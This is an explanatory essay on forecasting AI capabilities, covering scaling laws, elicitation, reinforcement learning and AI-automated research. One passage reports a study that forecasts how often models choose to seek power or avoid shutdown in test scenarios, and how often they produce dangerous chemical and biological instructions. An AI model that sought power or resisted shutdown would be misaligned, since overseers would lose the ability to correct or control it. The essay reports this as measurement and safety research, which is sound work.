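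It is unclear why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might teach the model something it would otherwise have learned at a larger scale, or it might bring out an ability the model already has. Giving the model more examples in its prompt had almost no effect on the threshold, but changing the weights in a very restricted way (a rank-1 update) worked about as well as changing them freely. These results seem to me to fit better with an ability that is already mostly there, although Snell and colleagues leave the question open.

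### A few numbers that stand for many tests

Training a series of models is expensive, and most families include only three to five sizes. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses models that others have already trained. It covers 77 models from 21 families, scored on eight measures of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other abilities.

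Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others. Ruan and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly an average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%. The other two mainly reflected reasoning and programming.

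If S is a model's position on these few scales and C is its training compute, then within one family

S ≈ θ·log C + ν

where θ and ν differ between families. One family may gain more from each tenfold increase in compute than another. The error rate E on a more complex task then depends on S in the same way for all families:

log(E/(1 − E)) ≈ b·S + a

The constants b and a are properties of the task, so a forecaster can fit the second formula to models from many developers, including developers that don't disclose their compute.

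This approach fills the gaps between the few model sizes in each family, so an apparent jump may turn out to be a steep but smooth S-curve. Ruan and colleagues report that they predicted several supposedly emergent abilities using results from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. They also predicted GPT-4's scores on agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions, using results from models weaker than GPT-3.5.

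The second formula still needs models that score differently on the task in question. If every model scores at chance, there is no slope to fit. The 97% figure is also limited, because it describes three combinations of only eight scores. An ability that barely affects those eight scores could vary a great deal between models with the same S.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler version on 38 models, using only the first combination of scores. They fitted their formulas to earlier models and predicted the best scores of later ones. Predicting the combined score from release date, and then a benchmark score from the combined score, gave a typical error of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted the benchmark score directly from the date. With training compute in place of release date, the errors were 10.5 points for the two-step method and 11.9 for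 the direct one. Release date may have worked better in the two-step method because it reflects improvements in methods as well as growth in compute.

Forecasters can also look for simpler tasks that tend to improve before the hard one does. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes research in which small models' results on such proxy tasks helped predict later abilities. Predicting these abilities was harder than predicting ordinary ones, but possible.

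### Elicitation as a forecast

Elicitation means using prompts, tools or fine-tuning to bring out what a model can already do. It helps with forecasting because a result that takes experts weeks to get from today's model may be easy for anyone to get from the next one. Good elicitation also gives a better estimate of a model's present ability than a quick test does.

A model's score can depend heavily on the system built around it. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools and found that it solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The best publicly listed system using that model solved 62.2%. The weights were presumably the same, but the better system had more elaborate instructions and could use more computation.

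Pimpale and colleagues predicted that by January 2026, agents with simple tools would score 54% on SWE-bench and the best agents would score 87%. A SWE-bench forecast is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of agent, which changed the prediction by 33 points. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the two forecasts were only 11 points apart, probably because fewer people had tried to get good results on it. A small gap between simple and careful elicitation may just mean that little work has gone into elicitation so far.

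Thousands of developers fine-tune publicly available models for their own purposes, and together their efforts are a large-scale test of how much ability can be drawn out of those models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 such models from 2022 to 2026. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that 98% of the models fall below. The resulting curve is close to the best that developers have achieved with each amount of compute, but it is less sensitive to outliers than a curve of the highest scores would be.

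On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, models with only pre-training were already close to this curve, but they were far below it on mathematics and following instructions. A pre-trained model's poor score in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about what it could do after more training, while its score on a knowledge test is much more informative.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a curve fitted to models from one period still held for models from the next period. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, the curve kept rising from one period to the next, so developers were getting better results from the same pre-training compute. The final estimate for 10^24 FLOP was a score of 54% on a set of difficult mathematics problems.

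This is good evidence that some of these relations are stable over time, but Zhang and colleagues compared periods only where their ranges of compute overlapped, so they tested how well the curves predict newer models but not how well they extend to larger ones. They also note that a new kind of training could raise the whole curve. A forecaster would then see more models than expected above the old curve, which is a useful warning but comes after the new method is in use.

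### Forecasting rare outputs

Sometimes the model stays the same and only the number of uses grows. A developer may test a model on 1,000 requests before release, and the public may then send it millions. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. A test with 1,000 of those requests would produce no dangerous answers 99% of the time.

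Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the most worrying cases in the small test. For each request, they estimate the probability that the model produces the unwanted output, even if it didn't do so on a single try. They then fit a line to the ten highest probabilities to predict how the maximum grows with the number of requests. They assume that −log Q(n) follows a power law in n, where Q(n) is the probability that only one request in n exceeds.

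Suppose one request in 100 has a probability above 10^(−6) of producing an unwanted output, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^(−4). The base-10 logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests, one request in 10,000 has a probability above 0.2%, and one in 100,000 above 1.7%. Among 100,000 requests, a developer could then expect one that produces the unwanted output about once in 60 attempts, even though no request in the original test came close to that rate.

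Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 requests, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. However, most of these probabilities were tiny, so the errors were small in percentage points.

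Forecasts were more accurate in a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the typical error was a factor of about 1.5. Another experiment measured the probability that a model would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down in multiple-choice scenarios, under up to 90,000 different sets of instructions. Forecasts of the highest probability under any set of instructions were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small test had pushed the probability above 50%.

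Jones and colleagues made forecasts for at most about a thousandfold increase in requests, and drew the later requests from the same source as the earlier ones. Real users may ask about things the developer never tested, and attackers change their requests when the old ones fail. The kind of request then changes as well as the number, so the most worrying cases in the old sample may be a poor guide to the new ones.

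### A test has to exist first

Nearly all of these methods require someone to have already specified the task. PassUntil needs a program that can recognise a correct answer, and Snell and colleagues' method needs training examples, often several hundred. Jones and colleagues need a description of the behaviour they are worried about. NeuNeu, which Hu and colleagues built in 2026, can forecast scores on tasks it never trained on, but it still needs the new model's early scores on those tasks.

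These methods are therefore most useful for an ability that a forecaster has considered but that looked negligible. They can show that a model solves a problem once in 1,600 attempts, or that a little fine-tuning brings out an ability that ordinary prompts don't. The forecaster can then extrapolate from those measurements. If nobody has thought of the ability, nobody will have tested for it, so there will be no score of zero to investigate.

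## Inputs that earlier data barely contained: test-time compute, reinforcement learning and AI-run research

The early-warning methods above mostly look for weak signs of an ability as developers increase a familiar input, such as model size. They help less when developers start to increase a different one. That happened in 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It may be happening again as AI companies hand more of their own research to AI.

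### How a reasoning model learns

Developers turn a pre-trained language model into a reasoning model by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical version. The model writes 16 solutions to the same problem, each with a long stretch of working and then a final answer. A checker gives each solution a reward, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then calculates

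advantage = reward − average reward on that problem

and changes the weights so that solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right solution has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method needs a model that sometimes succeeds. The chance of at least one right solution in 16 is 1.6% for a model with a success rate of 0.1%, and 81% for a model with a success rate of 10%. This probably helps explain why it was so hard to predict from weaker models what reinforcement learning could do.

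The reward depends only on the final answer. But solutions that break a problem into steps, or that check a result and start again, tend to be right more often, so training makes them more common and test-time compute rises. Khatri and colleagues let their models use up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning before forcing an answer.

OpenAI tested o1 on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), OpenAI's chart shows the score rising from about 20% to about 80% as test-time compute increased a hundredfold. That is about 30 points for each tenfold increase, or 9 for each doubling. The gains must slow soon, because at this rate the score would reach 100% after less than another fivefold increase in compute.

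A user can also use test-time compute to make many separate attempts at a problem. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt at each, 83% when it gave the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring model chose among 1,000 answers.

### A jump that pre-training compute doesn't explain

GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model before o1, solved 12% of the same problems. OpenAI didn't publish the training compute of either model, so outsiders can't plot this jump against compute. R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is easier to analyse. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that reinforcement learning had raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 71.0%. Khatri and colleagues put that training at 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), only 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training.

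Suppose a forecaster had fitted AIME scores to the pre-training compute of earlier models and found a generous 30 points for each tenfold increase. R1-Zero has the same pre-training compute as the model it started from, so the forecaster would predict the same score for both. Counting the reinforcement learning as extra pre-training would add 3.75% to the compute and only half a point to the predicted score. The actual gain was 55 points, which would require about 70 times as much compute on the fitted curve.

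Earlier models had used very little reinforcement learning or test-time compute, so the forecaster might have fitted the data correctly and still made a wrong forecast. These two inputs are the z in the hidden term g(x, z).

In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report that the best scores on other tests also rose between about the start of 2025 and October that year. The best score went from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, and from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days. According to the article, developers achieved these gains largely without larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four broader measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

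### Could anyone have seen it coming?

Researchers had measured the value of test-time compute years before o1. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained versions of AlphaZero to play the board game Hex. AlphaZero searches through possible moves before each turn, and its user can set how long it searches. Jones found that a version with ten times more training compute could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the test-time compute. This meant that extra searching could make up for less training.

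In the same year, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI applied a similar idea to language models in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. One model wrote 100 solutions to a school mathematics problem, and another model, the verifier, chose the one most likely to be right. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without a verifier. Cobbe and colleagues compared the gain to a 30-fold increase in model size. But scores began to fall beyond about 400 solutions, apparently because a larger set of wrong solutions is more likely to contain one that the verifier wrongly rates highly.

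In 2022 Jason Wei, who also led the work on emergent abilities, and other colleagues showed that a prompt with a few worked examples could make a large model write out its steps. This chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM's score on the same kind of school problems from 18% to 57%. It helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, so anyone who tried it on small models would have concluded that it was useless. In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson wrote a report for Epoch AI on how training compute and test-time compute can be traded off.

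A forecaster in 2023 therefore had good evidence that test-time compute mattered, and could have roughly estimated its effect on school mathematics. It was much less clear how to get further gains. Giving the verifier more solutions stopped helping after a few hundred, and one can add worked examples to a prompt only once. Reinforcement learning trained the model to make use of longer reasoning, but there was little public data on how well that would work in a large language model.

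Forecasters could probably have foreseen the direction, but not the size or date. Knowing the direction would still have been enough to reject any forecast that set the extra term to zero. Forecasters could also have widened their range upwards and watched for a method that removed the verifier's limit.

### Reinforcement learning gets its own curve

Once developers were using the new input heavily, researchers could vary it and fit curves to the results. Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on this. They held back 1,000 mathematics problems from training and measured R, the share of attempts at them that succeeded after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Their formula is

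R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises.

They fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and predicted the scores up to 100,000. The actual scores followed the prediction closely. With a larger model, they successfully predicted the scores at 45,000 GPU-hours from the first 16,000.

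The formula can distinguish a training method that improves quickly from one that has a higher ceiling. Suppose a fast method has a ceiling of 52% and a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours, while a slow method has a ceiling of 61% and a C_mid of 3,000, and both start at 25% with B = 1. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the fast method leads by 38.5% to 34%. After 10,000, the slow method leads by 52.7% to 49.5%, so a developer who compared them only on short runs would choose the method that does worse on long ones.

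Those two ceilings are real. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% just by using more digits for the arithmetic in the model's final layer. One set of chips writes the solutions and another updates the weights, and small rounding differences between them had been disrupting the training. Fitted constants can therefore mislead, since anyone who extrapolated the old curve would have mistaken a rounding problem for a limit of reinforcement learning.

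*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped formula with a simpler one in which the score rises by a fixed amount whenever compute doubles. The paper argues that most training runs end long before the plateau, so the simpler formula may be good enough. Both formulas fitted the data almost perfectly. Their predictions for up to twice the compute were very reliable in mathematics and less so in coding and planning.

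A test over a twofold increase in compute can't show which formula is right, though. Suppose a run with B = 1 starts at 25%, has a ceiling of 61%, and has just reached its midpoint of 43%. At twice the compute, the S-curve gives 49.0%, and a straight line that continues the current slope against the logarithm of compute gives 49.2%. At 50 times the compute, the S-curve gives 60% and the line gives 78%. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss across a 10,000-fold increase in compute, and no published prediction for reinforcement learning comes close to that range.

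The curve also applies to only one starting model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, notes that the larger model in Khatri and colleagues' study overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using only a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. The gains from reinforcement learning therefore depend on pre-training, and a forecast has to account for both.

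The early growth in reinforcement learning compute also cannot continue for long. According to Khatri and colleagues, it rose more than tenfold between o1 and OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3. A company that starts by using 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training can multiply that amount by about 27 before the two are equal. Most further growth then has to come from a larger total compute budget.

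### What the new inputs cost

Toby Ord thinks this kind of progress will be expensive. In a series of essays summarised in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he argues that reinforcement learning scales much worse than pre-training or test-time compute, and that most of the recent gains in reasoning came from letting models use more test-time compute.

Ord's concern is partly that the cost of test-time compute can't be spread across users the way the cost of training can. If a developer spends $100 million on training and customers ask a billion questions, the training costs 10 cents a question, and with ten billion questions it costs one cent. But if each answer takes $1 of test-time compute, it takes $1 however many customers there are. According to Ord, reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs, so users have to pay for the gains every time.

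Ord also compares the two curves in OpenAI's o1 chart. As Epoch AI reads them, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to about 66%, while a hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised it from about 20% to about 80%. Ord treats the reinforcement learning curve as half as steep, so matching the gain from 100 times the test-time compute would take twice as many tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute, or 10,000 times as much.

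That number is very sensitive to the slope. The percentages just given imply about 4,300 times instead of 10,000, and a training method with twice the slope would need only 100 times as much compute. Epoch AI notes that Khatri and colleagues' method had more than twice the slope of an older one (though at a much smaller scale than o1), and that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's compute axes. It accepts that test-time compute often looks like the more efficient way to improve performance on tasks a model can already sometimes do. Ord's conclusion also fits two later comparisons, from o1 to o3 and from o3 to GPT-5, so the ranking may well be right even if the figure of 10,000 is unreliable.

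Epoch AI also replies that the cost of a given level of performance falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year. To get about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI warns that cheap models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks, so the real decline may be slower.

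Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that longer tasks take AI more computation just as they take a person more hours, and that this alone doesn't make AI less economical. The relevant measure is AI's cost as a share of what a person would cost. In a related analysis, Redwood Research found that this share had not increased across successive leading models on tasks that each model completes about half the time. Ord had found moderate evidence in similar data that hourly costs at the frontier were rising exponentially.

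These disagreements matter more for forecasting when ordinary firms will use AI to solve a problem than for forecasting when any AI will first solve it. Ordinary use depends heavily on whether Epoch AI's price trend lasts, but a company may pay a high price once to demonstrate the first solution.

### When AI does AI research

Forecasters could name AI-run research as a factor long before it had any measurable effect on progress. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow (quoted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026).

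A small model shows how its effect could grow. It simplifies one by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, so that doubling A halves the compute needed for a given performance. Let R be research effort, which comes from people and from AI:

growth rate of A = k · R^λ / A^β

R = H · (1 + s·A^m)

H is human effort, and k is a constant that sets the speed. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. A equals 1 at the start, when AI contributes s times as much as people do. The exponent m sets how fast AI's contribution grows as algorithms improve. If s is 1%, a forecaster who leaves AI out of the equation will fit the early data very well.

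Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up with no additional people or computing power. To find the condition for that, let w be AI's share of research effort. A 1% increase in A raises AI's contribution by m%, and total effort by w·m%. This speeds up growth by λ·w·m%, while the greater difficulty of new ideas slows it by β%. Growth therefore speeds up when

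(λ/β) · w · m > 1

Good's argument leaves out β. If ideas get harder to find fast enough, machines can design better machines forever without an explosion.

Here is what happens with λ = β = 1, m = 2 and s = 1%, when human effort stays the same:

| A | AI's share of research effort | Growth rate compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.36 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 30 | 90% | 0.33 |
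| 100 | 99% | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 9.9 |

The condition holds once AI's share passes 50%, at A = 10, which is also where growth is slowest. A forecaster at that point would have seen progress slow for a long time and would have good reason to extrapolate the slowdown, just as the feedback began to speed progress up. Real companies keep hiring people and buying chips, which would hide the slowdown.

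*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a reproduction number like the one for epidemics. When this number is above 1, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. The speed of progress is a poor guide to whether the feedback sustains itself, because the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be rapid while the number is below 1.

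### How much research AI already does

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an estimate that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

Expressed as odds, the share rose at least 35-fold in six months, from at most 1:99 to about 1:3. Another 35-fold rise would bring it to about 92%. But companies presumably hand over the easiest work first, and two readings aren't enough to tell how much harder the rest is. Leading a quarter of the projects also isn't the same as supplying a quarter of the research effort, and w in the equation is the share of effort.

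OpenAI's spending shows a similar change. In a chart that Willison (2026) describes, the cost of the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 by late August.

The resulting speedup in research is harder to estimate. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculates that coding agents must have at least doubled a researcher's total output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. METR (2026) had earlier criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, citing its small sample, the framing of its questions, and the general difficulty of getting accurate answers to them.

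### Has progress sped up?

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Two months later METR published a different result, after spending about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimated that the overall pace was about twice what it had been, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible.

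The newest models account for some of the change in the estimates. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had given a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Outside forecasters normally have only the public models, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with those alone, one could still argue that there was a single step upwards and the rate otherwise didn't change.

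METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, or a little over a third of all current progress. Most of this comes from AI assisting human researchers, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

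There are good reasons for caution about these numbers. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could help other companies speed up. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, add that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade.

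Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, mentions the further objection that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's finding about training compute addresses part of this objection, but a company can also use compute to run more experiments. The post also reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI.

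### Can the feedback sustain itself?

Even if the doubling is real, we can't answer this question from it, because Anthropic kept adding other resources at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues, some of whom are researchers at METR, try to answer it by estimating each part of the condition separately.

They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, which makes λ/β about 1. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that a model gains about 6.5 ECI points when algorithms become e (about 2.7) times as efficient, so one point takes an efficiency improvement of about 15%. The feedback then sustains itself if each one-point gain also raises research effort by about 15%.

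The observed effect seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. Studies at that time hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining.

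Naam is much more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculating that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A difference in the assumed productivity gain could produce a gap of that size. To show this, the following table spreads each gain over the same 16 points and compares it with Cunningham and colleagues' threshold.

| Assumed gain in productivity | Gain per ECI point | How much stronger the feedback would have to be |
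|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 7 times |
| 2 times | 4% | 3.6 times |
| 4 times | 9% | 1.8 times |
| 12 times | 17% | about at the threshold |

The gains of 1.4 and 2 times are the ends of the range in a METR survey of technical workers. Infobae reports that the gain of 12 times comes from informal polls of Anthropic's staff in October 2026, which METR considers very weak evidence. That gain is for an unreleased model that probably scores higher than Opus 4.8, so the true gain per point is probably less than 17%. All these figures also overstate the gain in research effort, because people's work is only one part of research. But averages over 16 points could understate the present effect if most of the gain came from the latest models, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point has been rising.

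Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's other objections. He argues that AI could automate only short pieces of research in OpenAI's data, and that each further improvement is harder to find and takes far more money and compute. He also saw no sign in September that AI progress was accelerating. METR's report has weakened this last objection but not the others. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from very weak to very strong in a few years by pursuing many easy gains with enormous persistence.

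### What could stop it

An acceleration may also be temporary. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's compute to zero, the total falls only by half, so efficiency doubles and then stops improving. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing programs run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. Those speedups are limited too, since a program that already uses its chips at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

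Compute for experiments is another possible limit. Only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. If researchers can test their ideas only in large experiments, a million AI researchers would have to wait for the same chips. Data may also run short. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can produce its own practice problems in mathematics and coding, where checking an answer is easier than finding one, but that this is harder in areas without such checks.

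One test of AI's unaided research gave modest results. Over 82 steps, contributors to an open project had made a small language model train 33 times faster. METR estimated that each 1% improvement had taken people about 16 hours of work, much of it on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 to improve an already highly optimised version. The Decoder reports that AI agents had made only small contributions so far. The models were from the first half of 2026, and such results go out of date quickly.

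METR's November report found no major bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. But METR said it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study and wasn't confident in that conclusion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also describes the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed, though it suggests that feedback from automated AI research could be strong enough to overcome two obstacles, that new ideas get harder to find and that some tasks are hard to automate.

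Reinforcement learning became easier to forecast once researchers could train the same model with different amounts of it. AI's effect on a company's research can't be tested the same way, because nobody can rerun the company's year with less AI. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing how much progress they make. Since that would be expensive, they also suggest using AI labour in place of human labour in the experiment, or asking research managers how much faster they would advance with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

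## Extrapolating combined scores and task length over time

The effects of compute, new training methods and AI-run research are hard to separate, so a forecaster might instead measure how capable the best models are overall, plot the results against release dates, and extend the line. Forecasters mostly use either the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or METR's time horizon, which measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do.

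### Many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark gives a short record. Weak models all score near zero on a hard test and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one, so the test distinguishes only the models in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the method behind the ECI, joins many such short records by fitting

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

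The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never run on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models and benchmarks link them. The zero point is arbitrary, and the paper sets it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, the formula would give GPT-4 a score of 17% and GPT-5 93%. The published index, the ECI, uses larger numbers, about 126 for GPT-4 and 150 for GPT-5, so one unit in the paper is about 23 ECI points.

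The best models' capability rises in a roughly straight line over time, by about 0.55 units a year. The method didn't build in this trend, because the fit doesn't use release dates or compute.

A single number hides differences between models. The formula predicts too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and too high a score for several Claude models on GeoBench, which involves images. The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice, and a skill that no benchmark covers doesn't affect the index.

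### Task length as a measure of ability

METR uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, which take a human expert anywhere from one second to over 20 hours. A model typically attempts each task eight times. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the formula for its success rate is

success rate = σ(β · (log h − log t))

where t is the time the task takes a person. METR chooses h and β separately for each model to fit its results best. The model succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, which is its 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For any other success rate p, the horizon is

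h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

A model with a 50% horizon of four hours therefore has an 80% horizon of one hour if β is 1, but only 15 minutes if β is 0.5.

According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), a four-hour horizon means that the model can replace four hours of human labour with a 50% success rate, not that it can work alone for four hours. The model is usually much faster than the person.

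The measurements are also imprecise. In January 2026 METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the lengths of the others. METR calculates that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 were.

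The formula can even give a model a shorter horizon for doing better. METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is about 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

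The two measures broadly agree. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that a model's capability C predicts its horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85) by the formula

horizon in minutes ≈ exp(3.69·C − 4.58)

Each additional unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by about 40, so an error of 0.1 units changes the predicted horizon by about 45%. A forecast that is close to the actual ECI score can therefore still have a large error when converted to hours.

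### Do combined measures absorb new inputs?

A combined score appeals to forecasters who worry about overlooking a source of progress, because it counts every improvement, whatever the cause. The effects of reinforcement learning, for example, show up in the data even if the forecaster has never heard of the technique.

The effects of new inputs show up in a trend only after the fact. Suppose familiar inputs add 8 points a year to the ECI, and then a new method starts to add another 7. The old trend line falls 7 points further behind each year. Once the forecaster refits it, the line predicts well again, at 15 points a year, even if nobody can say what the new method was. An old trend accounts for a new input correctly only if similar inputs arrived at a similar pace in the past, because the slope then already includes their effects.

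These numbers are close to the real ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that capability growth sped up in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from about 8 to 16 ECI points. Claude 3 Opus, the best model just before then, had a capability of 1.67. Extending the old slope from there to August 2025 gives 2.17, but GPT-5 reached 2.65. Under the paper's conversion, 2.17 corresponds to a time horizon of half an hour and 2.65 to three hours.

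The paper also tested a cutoff at the start of September 2024, just before OpenAI announced o1. This date was chosen to make the test hard, since every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. The extrapolation was only slightly too low over the following year, perhaps because growth had already sped up before the cutoff. A forecaster who knew nothing about reasoning models would therefore have predicted the combined score reasonably well by extrapolating the trend.

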